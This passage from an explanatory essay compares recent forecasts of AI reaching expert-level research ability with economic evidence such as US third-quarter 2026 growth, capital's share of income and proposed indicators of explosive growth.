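Forecasts about AI have changed much faster than the economy has. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

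It is possible to accept the argument for explosive growth without expecting such growth this decade. Ege Erdil wrote the paper on explosive growth with Besiroglu, but in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026) he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

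These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of economic output. Even if sufficiently advanced AI were certain to arrive, Davidson's estimates would put the chance of explosive growth at only a little over a third. AI might replace AI researchers and still leave people doing most of the world's physical work for years.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but an annual rate is the growth that four such quarters in a row would produce. Output rose by about 1.1 per cent in the quarter. If it grows at an annual rate of 2 per cent for the next three quarters, growth over the four quarters will be 2.6 per cent.

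Quarterly rates also swing for reasons unrelated to technology. In the third quarter of 2020, American output grew at an annual rate of over 30 per cent because businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such recoveries by requiring output to be 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year.

The 4.3 per cent figure is ambiguous in another way. Axios attributes part of the latest upward revision to business investment driven by AI infrastructure construction. A new data centre counts as output when it is built, whether or not its AI ever raises productivity. Both sides would expect such a boom, because investors would also build data centres if they were overestimating AI.

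### Early signs that would separate the views

Growth rates could soon rule out the more extreme forecasts. Under the rough rule for detecting a new trend, a jump in productivity growth from 2 to 6 per cent a year would be detectable within about a year, while a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent would take 36 years to detect. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the path for the next 75 years is indistinguishable whether machines eventually do everything or some tasks always need people.

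The split of income between capital and labour might give earlier evidence. If machines were permanently replacing labour, the share of income going to owners of capital should climb towards 100 per cent, but it should stay near its present level or eventually fall if human work remained the scarce input. By Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business, capital's share rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, before AI could have had much effect, so a further rise would not by itself be evidence of AI's effect.

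Prices and spending should also differ. Where weak links dominate, whatever AI does becomes very cheap and accounts for a shrinking share of spending, as food did when farming became more productive. In a restored loop, revenue from AI systems would cover the cost of building more, so the stock of computing equipment could keep growing quickly without new outside investment. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of approaching explosive growth and found none. Davidson took their absence as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years.

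Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes. If the rounds were getting shorter, the loop would be speeding up, and if they stopped getting shorter, that would count against a singularity. But Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way, because returns that are rising now may fall later.
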